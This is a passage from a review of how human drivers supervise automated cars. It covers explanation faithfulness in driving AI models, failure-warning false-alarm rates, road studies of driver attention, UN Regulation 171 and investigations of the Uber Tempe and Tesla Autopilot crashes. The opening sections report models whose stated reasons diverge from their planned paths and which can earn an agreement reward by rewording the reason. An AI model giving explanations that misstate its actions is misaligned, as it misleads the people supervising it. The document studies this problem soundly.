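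NVIDIA measured whether the model's reasons agreed with its paths. A program converted each path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compared them with those described in the text. The model scored 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 if either didn't or the program couldn't interpret the text. The researchers then tried different rewards during training.

| Training | Quality of reasons (0–5) | Agreement with path | Close encounters |
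|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for good reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded its system only for giving good reasons, the reasons improved but matched the car's planned actions less often. Anyone who read only the explanations would have thought the system had become easier to understand. Rewarding agreement between reasons and actions largely fixed this, although about one case in six still failed the agreement check after NVIDIA added the safety reward.

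But agreement doesn't show that the reason caused the path. The car that stops for the van but displays "Stopping for red light" would get a perfect score. The model can also earn the reward by changing its reason to fit the path, rather than its path to fit the reason.

NVIDIA found that training the model to generate reasons improved its driving. In difficult scenes, the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the model's six predictions fell from 0.99 to 0.87 m. This doesn't prove that the model's path depends on the reasons it generates, because learning to generate them could simply help it detect what matters in a scene.

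### Changing the stated reason

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with different kinds of information missing. The full version was trained to reason before planning and received camera images and a text description of the car's speed, recent movement and route. The table shows scores out of 100 for three-second plans. The first column of scores compares the plan with what a human driver did, and the second comes from simulations in which the car follows the plan.

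| Version | Compared with human | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No reasoning or images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| No speed, recent movement or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Full version, with its stated decision replaced by an incompatible one | 92.4 | 92.2 |

Replacing the decision barely changed the scores, but neither did removing the images. A car can usually do well for three seconds by continuing what it was already doing, so these scores may be a poor measure of how it handles the rare moments when it has to respond to something new.

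In another, more worrying test, they reversed the sideways part of the car's recent movement in the text description, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but kept the images the same. In every sample they inspected, the model's reasoning still fitted the scene, for example by including a left turn, but its path followed the false history and went the other way. A supervising driver who relied on this reasoning would be reassured just as the car turned the wrong way.

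Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured changes in the path itself, which is more sensitive than an overall score. They took the reasons that four driving models had generated and reversed their meaning. For example, they replaced a reason to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear. Because any change of wording might shift the path slightly, they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

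effect of meaning = path change after reversing the reason − path change after paraphrasing it

The effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras. The researchers also removed objects that the models had named as reasons, such as a vehicle ahead, and checked whether the new reasons and paths reflected the removal. Overall, they concluded that the models' reasons were only weakly connected to their driving.

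Other recent tests had similar results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, but the paths were nearly identical as long as the models had either images or the car's recent movement. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) removed the reasoning, which slightly improved the planning of three models, including NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2, and slightly worsened that of a fourth.

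A good driving system should ignore a false reason. If the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should stop whatever the inserted text says. But if the car would have taken the same path given the opposite reason, the reason didn't determine the path, and so doesn't explain it.

The reason and the path could still have a common cause. If the same internal signal caused the network both to brake and to mention a pedestrian, the text would be a useful sign of what the network had detected. Removing objects from the images helps to test this, and the weak connection that Manalu and colleagues found suggests that drivers shouldn't count on it. Most of these are research models, however, and Tesla's and Waymo's commercial systems may behave differently.

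Researchers are trying to make a model's planned path match its stated reason more closely. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes models trained to follow instructions, rewards for agreement, and monitors that flag or reject a path that contradicts the stated reason. It adds that firm guarantees still come mainly from rule-based software outside the model. A monitor would also need much higher agreement than the 0.83 NVIDIA reported. At that level, it would flag about 17% of plans, many of them probably harmless.

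### Predicting a failure without explaining it

Some systems only warn that the car may be about to fail. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) trained a separate model to predict when a driving network would fail, so that a person could take over. This reduced failures, but one of the paper's main examples allowed for manual driving 25% of the time. That might suit a safety operator, but few owners would want to take over that much.

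*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) describes a warning system that detects unfamiliar images. It uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct camera images from normal driving. The network reconstructs unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests that the car has met conditions it wasn't trained for. The system warns when the error passes a threshold.

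The researchers tested it on three driving networks in a simulator, at up to 30 mph, in rain, snow, fog and darkness. They divided the driving into windows of about three seconds and counted a warning as correct if it came in the right window, which ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These results are for one of the two best versions.

| Threshold | Failures predicted | False alarms in familiar conditions | False alarms in unfamiliar conditions |
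|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% of windows | 11.9% of windows |
| Strict | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% of windows | 5.2% of windows |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the detailed results show 4.6% at that setting.

Four seconds of warning would help a driver who is already watching the road, since the driver in the theory section's lorry example had only about two, but it would be short for a Level 3 user who is reading. Stocco and colleagues found that predictions were nearly as good six seconds ahead, but cautioned that this may be partly because the simulated weather worsened gradually. There are no such early signs when a pedestrian suddenly runs into the road.

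The system also detects unfamiliar scenes rather than mistakes. A white lorry on a sunny day may look much like the training images, so the system could fail to warn when the driving network misses the lorry.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses the driving system's uncertainty to predict failures. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to run several separately trained networks and measure how much their outputs differ. This method could flag a familiar-looking scene that the networks interpret differently, but not a lorry that they all miss.

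Vision-language models might help recognise poor visibility. When Xie and colleagues asked directly what was wrong with an image, the smaller Qwen2-VL chose the right answer 77% of the time for weather and lighting, but only 23% for sensor faults. They didn't test how early the model could warn drivers or how often it would warn them needlessly.

### How many warnings would be false

In the simulator, about 30% of the warnings were correct, because failures were common. Failures are much rarer on the road. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), Waymo and Cruise reported around 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles of testing in California from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, started by either the system or the test driver.

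Disengagements are only a rough guide to failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that human supervisors are imperfect, so some interventions are unnecessary and some failures go uncorrected. If a car has one serious failure every 10,000 miles and averages 30 mph, it fails once in about 333 hours of driving, or once in 400,000 three-second windows.

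If p is the share of windows that precede a failure, D the share of failures predicted and F the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that are real is:

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

With the simulator's detection rates and its false-alarm rates for familiar conditions, the results would be:

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | False alarms per 10,000 miles | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
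| Sensitive | 55 | 18,400 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Strict | 2.4 | 800 | 1 in 1,400 |

A driver would get a false alarm about once a minute at the sensitive setting. The strict setting is more bearable, but it misses 44% of failures, and a driver might get hundreds of false alarms before the first real warning. Bad weather makes failures more likely but also increases false alarms. Even if failures were 100 times as common, the strict setting would produce about 62 false alarms an hour, and only 1 warning in 370 would be real.

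For half the warnings to be real at the sensitive setting's detection rate, the system could give only about one false alarm every 430 hours, which is about 1/24,000 of the rate in the simulator. The requirement gets stricter as cars become safer, because a car that fails half as often can give only half as many false alarms to keep the same proportion.

The problem is less severe if the warning is more modest. "Poor visibility, watch closely" can be true and useful even if no crash follows, and the car needs to give it only once per fog bank rather than every three seconds. The car could also respond to a weak warning by slowing down slightly. A false alarm would then delay the trip by a few seconds instead of reducing the driver's trust.

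False alarms also matter less to engineers than to drivers. The strict setting's 800 false alarms per failure would annoy a driver, but an engineer could review them as three-second clips in only 40 minutes.

### What a driver could use in seconds

| Output | Supervising driver, within seconds | Engineer, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | Yes, at a glance | Yes |
| Outlines of detected objects | Yes, if the planning depends on them | Yes |
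| Failure warning | Yes, if false alarms are rare | Yes, to find clips worth checking |
| Attention map | No | Yes, after checking which regions had an effect |
| Sentence giving a reason | Rarely | As a possibility to test |
| Counterfactual | No | Yes |

The planned path is the most promising output to show a driver because the car steers by it. If the line runs through a lorry, the driver can see that something is wrong without knowing the cause. However, the car may not follow the path shown, since the software may replace the plan about ten times a second. Drivers also have to notice the line, and the simulator experiment by Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that showing it made them intervene more often.

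Outlines are more reliable in a modular system because the planning program uses the same list of objects. An end-to-end network might outline the lorry correctly and still plan a path through it.

Even when a car can generate an explanation quickly, people need much longer to hear it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers long verbal reasoning too slow for real-time driving, but *Alpamayo-R1* reports generating a 40-token reason, or roughly 30 words, in 0.07 seconds. Reading it aloud would take about 12 seconds, during which the model could produce more than 100 new plans.

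Counterfactuals take even longer. Manalu and colleagues needed 1,332 outlines to remove the objects that one model had named in 157 cases. Each outline marked one object in one image, and people reviewed and corrected them. The team also had to discard edits that left clues, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights. Engineers investigating a crash can spend days on this work.

Software can narrow down where engineers should look. *DRARL* (2025) describes a method that searches the data from before a disengagement for the object and the moment that caused it. In one case, it identified the moment when a pedestrian began to speed up. In another, it picked out which of several parked and moving vehicles had cut in. It also correctly recognised 568 of 600 frames from disengagements that weren't due to a failure of the driving software, which could save engineers from trying to fix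 software that was working.

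## Observations and surveys of drivers on public roads

Researchers who observe ordinary driving can follow people for weeks in real traffic, which is rarely possible in an experiment. But they can't choose when the car makes a mistake, so most of what they record is routine driving.

### What each source leaves out

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented cars | Where drivers look, and when they brake or steer | Usually crashes, because the samples are too small |
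| Owners' videos | Real mistakes, including unusual ones | Uneventful driving, and often the driver's face |
| Test-fleet reports | When trained drivers took over, and sometimes why | Ordinary owners |
| Surveys and interviews | What drivers thought and why they acted | Exact times, and anything drivers have forgotten |

All these sources tend to miss mistakes that nobody noticed. A driver who doesn't realise the car has run a red light won't take over, post the video or mention it in an interview. Without a count of these mistakes, researchers can't work out what share drivers catch.

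### Autopilot drivers who missed nothing

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Fridman and colleagues (2019) reviewed 18,928 disengagements of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. They found 8,729 "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. They concluded that the driver had been vigilant in every case.

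Rei, in *MIT Study*, reports that drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of the situations and responded rapidly in 4.5%, with the remaining 4.9% classed as "other". Only the rapid responses, about 390 cases, clearly show how people coped with a problem they hadn't already prevented. Finding no misses in 390 cases is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1 in 130.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers looked only at disengagements. If Autopilot made a mistake and the driver did nothing, Autopilot may have stayed on, in which case the mistake would not be in the data.

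The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* raises several other objections. The data included no crashes. Some participants were Tesla owners who had volunteered through online forums and similar channels, and they may have wanted Autopilot to look safe. Others borrowed cars from MIT, which had checked their driving records and given them more training than a typical buyer gets.

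The researchers acknowledged that drivers may have stayed alert partly because Autopilot was imperfect and they had learned its weaknesses. If so, people might supervise a better system less well. The study is good evidence that motivated drivers can anticipate many problems in a system that often needs help, but weak evidence about rare failures.

### Test drivers who react in under a second

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, and the reports from 2015 to 2017 included reaction times. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reviews several analyses of these times, which found averages of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds. That is shorter than the 1.13 seconds it cites for braking in an ordinary car, and less than a third of the 2.72-second average in the takeover experiments.

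California measured the time from the car's alert about a technical failure until the test driver took manual control. The figures therefore exclude failures that the car didn't alert the driver to. They also don't measure whether the driver then did the right thing.

The companies measured and reported these times themselves, and their trained test drivers are a poor guide to how quickly ordinary owners would respond. Some of the analysts expected reaction times to increase as test drivers came to trust the cars.

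*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an analysis in which test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements, because they disliked what the car was doing or didn't trust it enough to wait. Most disengagements may therefore not have involved an alert. In terms of signal detection theory, these drivers had a low threshold for intervening, which suits a safety operator better than an owner.

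The reports also don't reliably show how often cars needed help. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), California's definition of a disengagement was too imprecise for companies to report every safety-relevant one in the same way.

### Where ordinary drivers look

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied where drivers looked before and after 290 motorway disengagements. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than after switching to manual driving. Their most frequent and longest glances were downwards or to the centre of the dashboard, for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than 2 seconds. In the theory section's lorry example, the driver has little more than 2 seconds to react.

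Drivers didn't make up for this by looking at the road longer between glances. But the disengagements were not emergencies, and drivers chose when to take over. They may have looked away mainly when the road was quiet. This would explain how drivers could look away more often with Autopilot on and still anticipate most of the tricky situations in the earlier MIT study.

*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* (Noble, Miles and colleagues, 2021) found similar behaviour in other cars, with people looking away for longer when automation was active than when it was available but switched off.

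Drivers can become less attentive within weeks of starting to use partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit organisation, studied drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist. They were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a later four-week trial with 29 drivers. Inattention increased over time in two of the three groups, and the third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

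### What regular users say

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. They found that 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their system as self-driving.

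Users of all three systems also said they were more likely to do other things while the automation was on. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) adds that many had needed to take over suddenly because the system did something unexpected, some of them while doing something they shouldn't have been. The survey includes only drivers who evidently coped well enough to answer it, so it can't show how often people fail to cope.

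The differences between brands may be partly due to design and advertising. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and its advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. But the owners also differed. For instance, most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35.

### Mistakes on video

Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 online videos of "micro accidents", their term for minor incidents such as swerving or braking sharply. They describe the driving systems as Level 3, but the drivers had to monitor them, which makes them Level 2 under SAE's definitions.

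| Type of incident | Videos | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky lane change or wrong turn | 118 | The car did nothing to correct it, so the driver had to |
| Unstable steering within the lane | 85 | The car gave a warning and the driver corrected it |
| Emergency braking or a near miss | 55 | The car slowed down or braked, not always with good reason |
| Breaking a traffic rule | 19 | The car did nothing to correct it |

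Only some of the drivers intervened, and Xiang and colleagues don't report how quickly. The videos rarely show what the driver was looking at. Owners may also prefer to post videos in which the car, rather than the owner, is at fault.

To test whether people could predict the incidents, the researchers showed 40 of the videos to online participants, stopping each one 0.4 seconds before the incident. Participants predicted that something would happen in only 61 of 189 responses. The paper's highlights describe this as two-thirds of drivers failing to recognise the risk, but the participants were watching a screen rather than supervising a car.

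The actual drivers may have done better because they could feel the car move and look around. But predicting an incident 0.4 seconds ahead would usually be too late to prevent it, since even the fastest drivers need about 0.75 seconds to respond. Every video led up to an incident, so nobody knows how often the participants would have predicted one during normal driving.

Viewers rated an incident as more likely when the car's screen showed that it had misread the lane markings than when the screen looked normal (4.8 versus 3.9 out of 7). When the screen showed that the car had misidentified an object, the rating was only 4.0. Viewers may have found a wrong lane line easier to spot than a wrong or missing object.

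### Taking over while the gap is still closing

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) contains the largest recent collection of takeovers, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. About two-thirds show carmakers' own systems, and the rest show openpilot, separate driver-assistance software. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the system switched off.

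Many of these takeovers had nothing to do with a mistake, because drivers also take over to turn or to stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou removed such cases, which left 6,206 takeovers. When drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, and braking commonly switches the system off, so this doesn't show that drivers were acting early.

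A better measure is the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still approaching the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

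The time to collision can keep falling even when the driver is braking hard enough. If the gap is s and the closing speed is c, it starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than:

c²/s

With a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, a driver would have to slow by 3.3 m/s² to keep the time to collision from falling. Slowing by 2 m/s² would still prevent the crash with 5 m to spare, but the time to collision would fall at first. So although the figure of 78.5% means that the danger often isn't over when takeover time ends, it doesn't mean that most drivers braked too late or too gently. Wang and Zhou estimate that the typical conflict took another 2.1 seconds to resolve, and that about a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

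The researchers separately reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, including 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those 323, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In 97 of the 323, the vehicle ahead was missing from the recorded data, appeared late or didn't match the video. The car may have failed to detect the vehicle in these cases, but the recordings can't show what the carmaker's own software had detected.

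Wang and Zhou also modelled how people braked after taking over, and used the model to estimate how they would have braked in the moments before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing the gap faster than it would have under the modelled braking. This fits the idea in the theory section that supervisors compare the car's driving with their own, although comparing the car with the model only slightly improved predictions of when people would take over.

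Interviews with Tesla users have produced similar findings. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) examined why users of Autopilot and a test version of FSD, or the cars themselves, switch the automation off. Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) used 103 such interviews to study how much control drivers really have. Drivers must be watching to judge whether the system is responding as it should, and Wang and Zhou cite Nordhoff's finding that drivers may take over when they think it no longer is.

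The clips include only takeovers and don't show where drivers were looking, so they can be used to study what happens once a driver acts, but not how often drivers fail to act.

### What driver monitoring measures

Level 2 cars monitor drivers to keep them attentive. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect touch or turning force, and a camera can track the driver's eyes or head. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking.

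A study of Autopilot shows how poorly a wheel sensor can measure attention. In the cars studied, the sensor registered a hand only if it moved the wheel. At least one hand was already on the wheel in 52% of the first-stage reminders for which the researchers could see the driver's hands. Drivers also stopped 126 reminders by moving the wheel with another part of the body, such as a knee.

A camera is better at detecting that someone is reading a phone, but it can't show whether a driver looking at the road wrongly expects the car to deal with an obstacle, as many of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track apparently did.

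### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation 171 requires Level 2 cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. In the original version, published on EUR-Lex, the car must ask drivers to put their hands back on the wheel after 5 seconds with their hands off it, or 10 if they are watching the road. The table shows how soon a car travelling faster than 10 km/h must respond if the driver looks away and doesn't look back.

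| Time since looking away | What the car must do | Distance travelled at 29 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 145 m |
| 8 s | Ask more forcefully, with sound or vibration | 230 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control | 380 m |
| 18 s | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 520 m |

These limits can prevent very long lapses, but 5 seconds is longer than many emergencies last. In the lorry example, the car reaches the lorry 4.1 seconds after the lorry comes into view. A driver who looked away just before the lorry appeared could crash without getting a reminder.

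Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as watching the road. A glance back at the road can count if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds, which is probably too short to judge how fast a gap is closing. Carmakers must decide how long the glance needs to be in each situation and have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away.

The regulation also requires the car's actions to remain controllable, even if the system fails, taking into account how long the driver may need to react, but it doesn't give a number of seconds. One method it suggests is limiting how strongly the system can steer, which would give a driver longer to correct a drift but wouldn't help if the car failed to brake for a lorry.

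Regulators may soon rely more on cameras. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a proposal to let cars omit hands-on requests on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. A UN working party has adopted a draft revision of the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed the revision's improved monitoring rules but was concerned that allowing more hands-off driving, and more manoeuvres started by the car, could bring driver-assistance systems too close to fully automated driving.

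The European Union has broader rules, which also cover cars without automation. According to *Driver-Net* (2025), new vehicles must have drowsiness warning systems from 7 July 2024 and distraction warning systems from 7 July 2026.

Partial automation systems on sale have varied widely in how quickly they alert drivers. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that one Nissan system gave visual and audible alerts after about six seconds. Seven others took more than 15 seconds to give two kinds of alert at once.

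### Whether monitoring makes drivers respond sooner

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot's first reminder was a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver didn't respond, Autopilot added sounds, and eventually slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

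| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Duration of first-stage reminders | 3.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |

Drivers learned to stop the reminders before they escalated, but those whose hands were off the wheel didn't put them back any faster. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and last weeks, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the car gave a reminder.

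The reminders could also be distracting. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder, but only 56% of the time during it, because many looked at the screen. A sound or seat vibration might avoid this.

Lockouts also became rarer, falling from nine in the first week to one in the last. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so this is weak evidence about drivers in general. It does show that a few drivers may ignore reminders repeatedly, and the car's ability to slow down by itself matters for them.

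The researchers measured how drivers responded to reminders, so these results don't show that driver monitoring helps people respond sooner to the car's mistakes. It probably helps in the worst cases, since a driver who has looked up after 8 seconds is better prepared to respond than one who is still reading after 30. The Swedish experiments suggest that it helps much less when drivers are watching the road but trust the car too much.

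Giving drivers more to do may also help. Some systems let drivers adjust the steering slightly without switching the automation off. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports that in a survey of 1,260 owners, those with such systems were 40 to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel. But the owners had chosen different cars, so the steering may not be the reason for the difference.

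### How the road compares with the laboratory

Road studies support the laboratory finding that people supervising a car become less attentive, and suggest that the decline continues for weeks. Drivers in Wang and Zhou's study braked harder when the gap was closing faster, as research on looming predicts.

Fridman and colleagues found no misses in 8,729 tricky situations on public roads, while 28% of the drivers on the Swedish track crashed. The results may differ because drivers could anticipate most of the situations on the road but didn't expect the failure tested on the track.

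Both results could be correct. Suppose that Autopilot silently failed to respond to an obstacle once every 100,000 miles, and that drivers missed 28% of these failures. The participants in the MIT study drove about 112,500 miles with Autopilot on, so they would have encountered about one such failure in total, and the chance that nobody missed one would be about 73%. A study of that size could therefore easily find no misses even if drivers missed rare failures as often as they did on the track.

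Reaction times differ for similar reasons. California's test drivers were waiting for something to go wrong, while many participants in the takeover experiments were busy with another task. The Autopilot drivers took 2.6 seconds on average to put a hand back on the wheel after a reminder, close to the experimental average of 2.72 seconds. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because a routine reminder is less urgent than most takeover requests and touching the wheel is easier than avoiding a crash.

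## Investigations of crashes with a human supervisor in the car

Crash investigations examine serious mistakes by the car that the driver failed to catch, which studies of ordinary driving rarely record. Investigators can often recover the car's speed, the software's records and sometimes video of the driver's face, and use them to work out what the driver could have seen and when.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

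On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't assign blame, examined the car's data and videos. The table is based on the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

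| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Not yet detected | None | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car is about 107 m away, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Car comes out of a curve, 74 m away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
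| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognised; braking held back for 1 second |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds; car plans to slow gently |
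| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but the software misclassified her and so predicted her movement wrongly. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, which would have shown that she was walking across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

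Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When only very hard or abrupt braking could prevent a collision, the software waited a second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

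Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so braking could have helped even after it was too late to stop.

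### What the operator could have known

The operator could have learned almost nothing from the car. A tablet showed the route and the vehicle's movement, and the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. If the alert had come 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software recognised the emergency, a very fast operator who braked fully 0.75 seconds later could have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to a little over 30. An operator who took 1.5 seconds to brake would still have been too late.

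The software's records show that it had changed its classification of Herzberg several times by 2.7 seconds before impact. Displaying these changes might have alerted an operator. But if the software also often reclassified harmless objects, operators would probably have learned to ignore the display.

NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that people could see considerably further than the car's video suggests. The video shows Herzberg only in the last 2 seconds, which makes her seem to appear suddenly. In a police test, an officer driving the Volvo at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 m away.

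The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. The shorter figure allows for the curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. Both figures seem to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time to impact. This slightly underestimates the available time, because a braking car takes longer to cover the remaining distance than a car at constant speed. With the braking force that police measured at the site, the formula in the theory section gives about 2.6 to 4.3 seconds, before subtracting the brief time the brakes take to engage. By either estimate, most attentive drivers would have had enough time.

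Even an attentive operator might have waited too long to intervene. The car was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn, which could have looked like a response to Herzberg. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, so she had seen the car handle it many times.

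The supervisor wasn't watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and Uber's poor management of predictable risks as a contributing cause. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. Afterward, Uber brought back the second operator, installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

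### Autopilot and hazards in plain view

One crash is not enough to tell whether the Tempe operator's failure was typical. In EA22002, its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. The others involved slippery roads or drivers who had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident.

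NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on 143 of the frontal crashes. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The last column of the table applies the theory section's formula to a stationary hazard, assuming a speed of 29 m/s and hard braking at 7 m/s².

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Time left before hard braking must start |
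|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | At least 8 seconds |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 3 to 8 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | Up to 3 seconds |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | None |

In more than half of these crashes, an attentive driver would therefore have had at least 3 seconds to respond at that speed. In the eight most sudden ones, the driver could not have stopped in time, but NHTSA points out that a prompt response could still have made the crash less severe.

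Most drivers responded very late or not at all. In the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

An earlier stage of the inquiry covered 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. According to NHTSA, no driver in the 11 crashes with suitable data took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, which, as in Tempe, was too late for people who were relying on the car to warn them.

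NHTSA concluded that the drivers weren't sufficiently engaged, even though they had met Autopilot's requirements for showing attention. Some were probably looking elsewhere, but braking records and sight lines can't show whether a driver was reading a phone or watching the hazard and expecting the car to stop. On the Swedish test track, none of the drivers who crashed had braked, although they were looking towards the obstacle, so their cars' logs would have looked much like those in NHTSA's files.

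NHTSA's evidence shows how much time drivers had more clearly than it shows why they didn't use it. The sample is also incomplete, because Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

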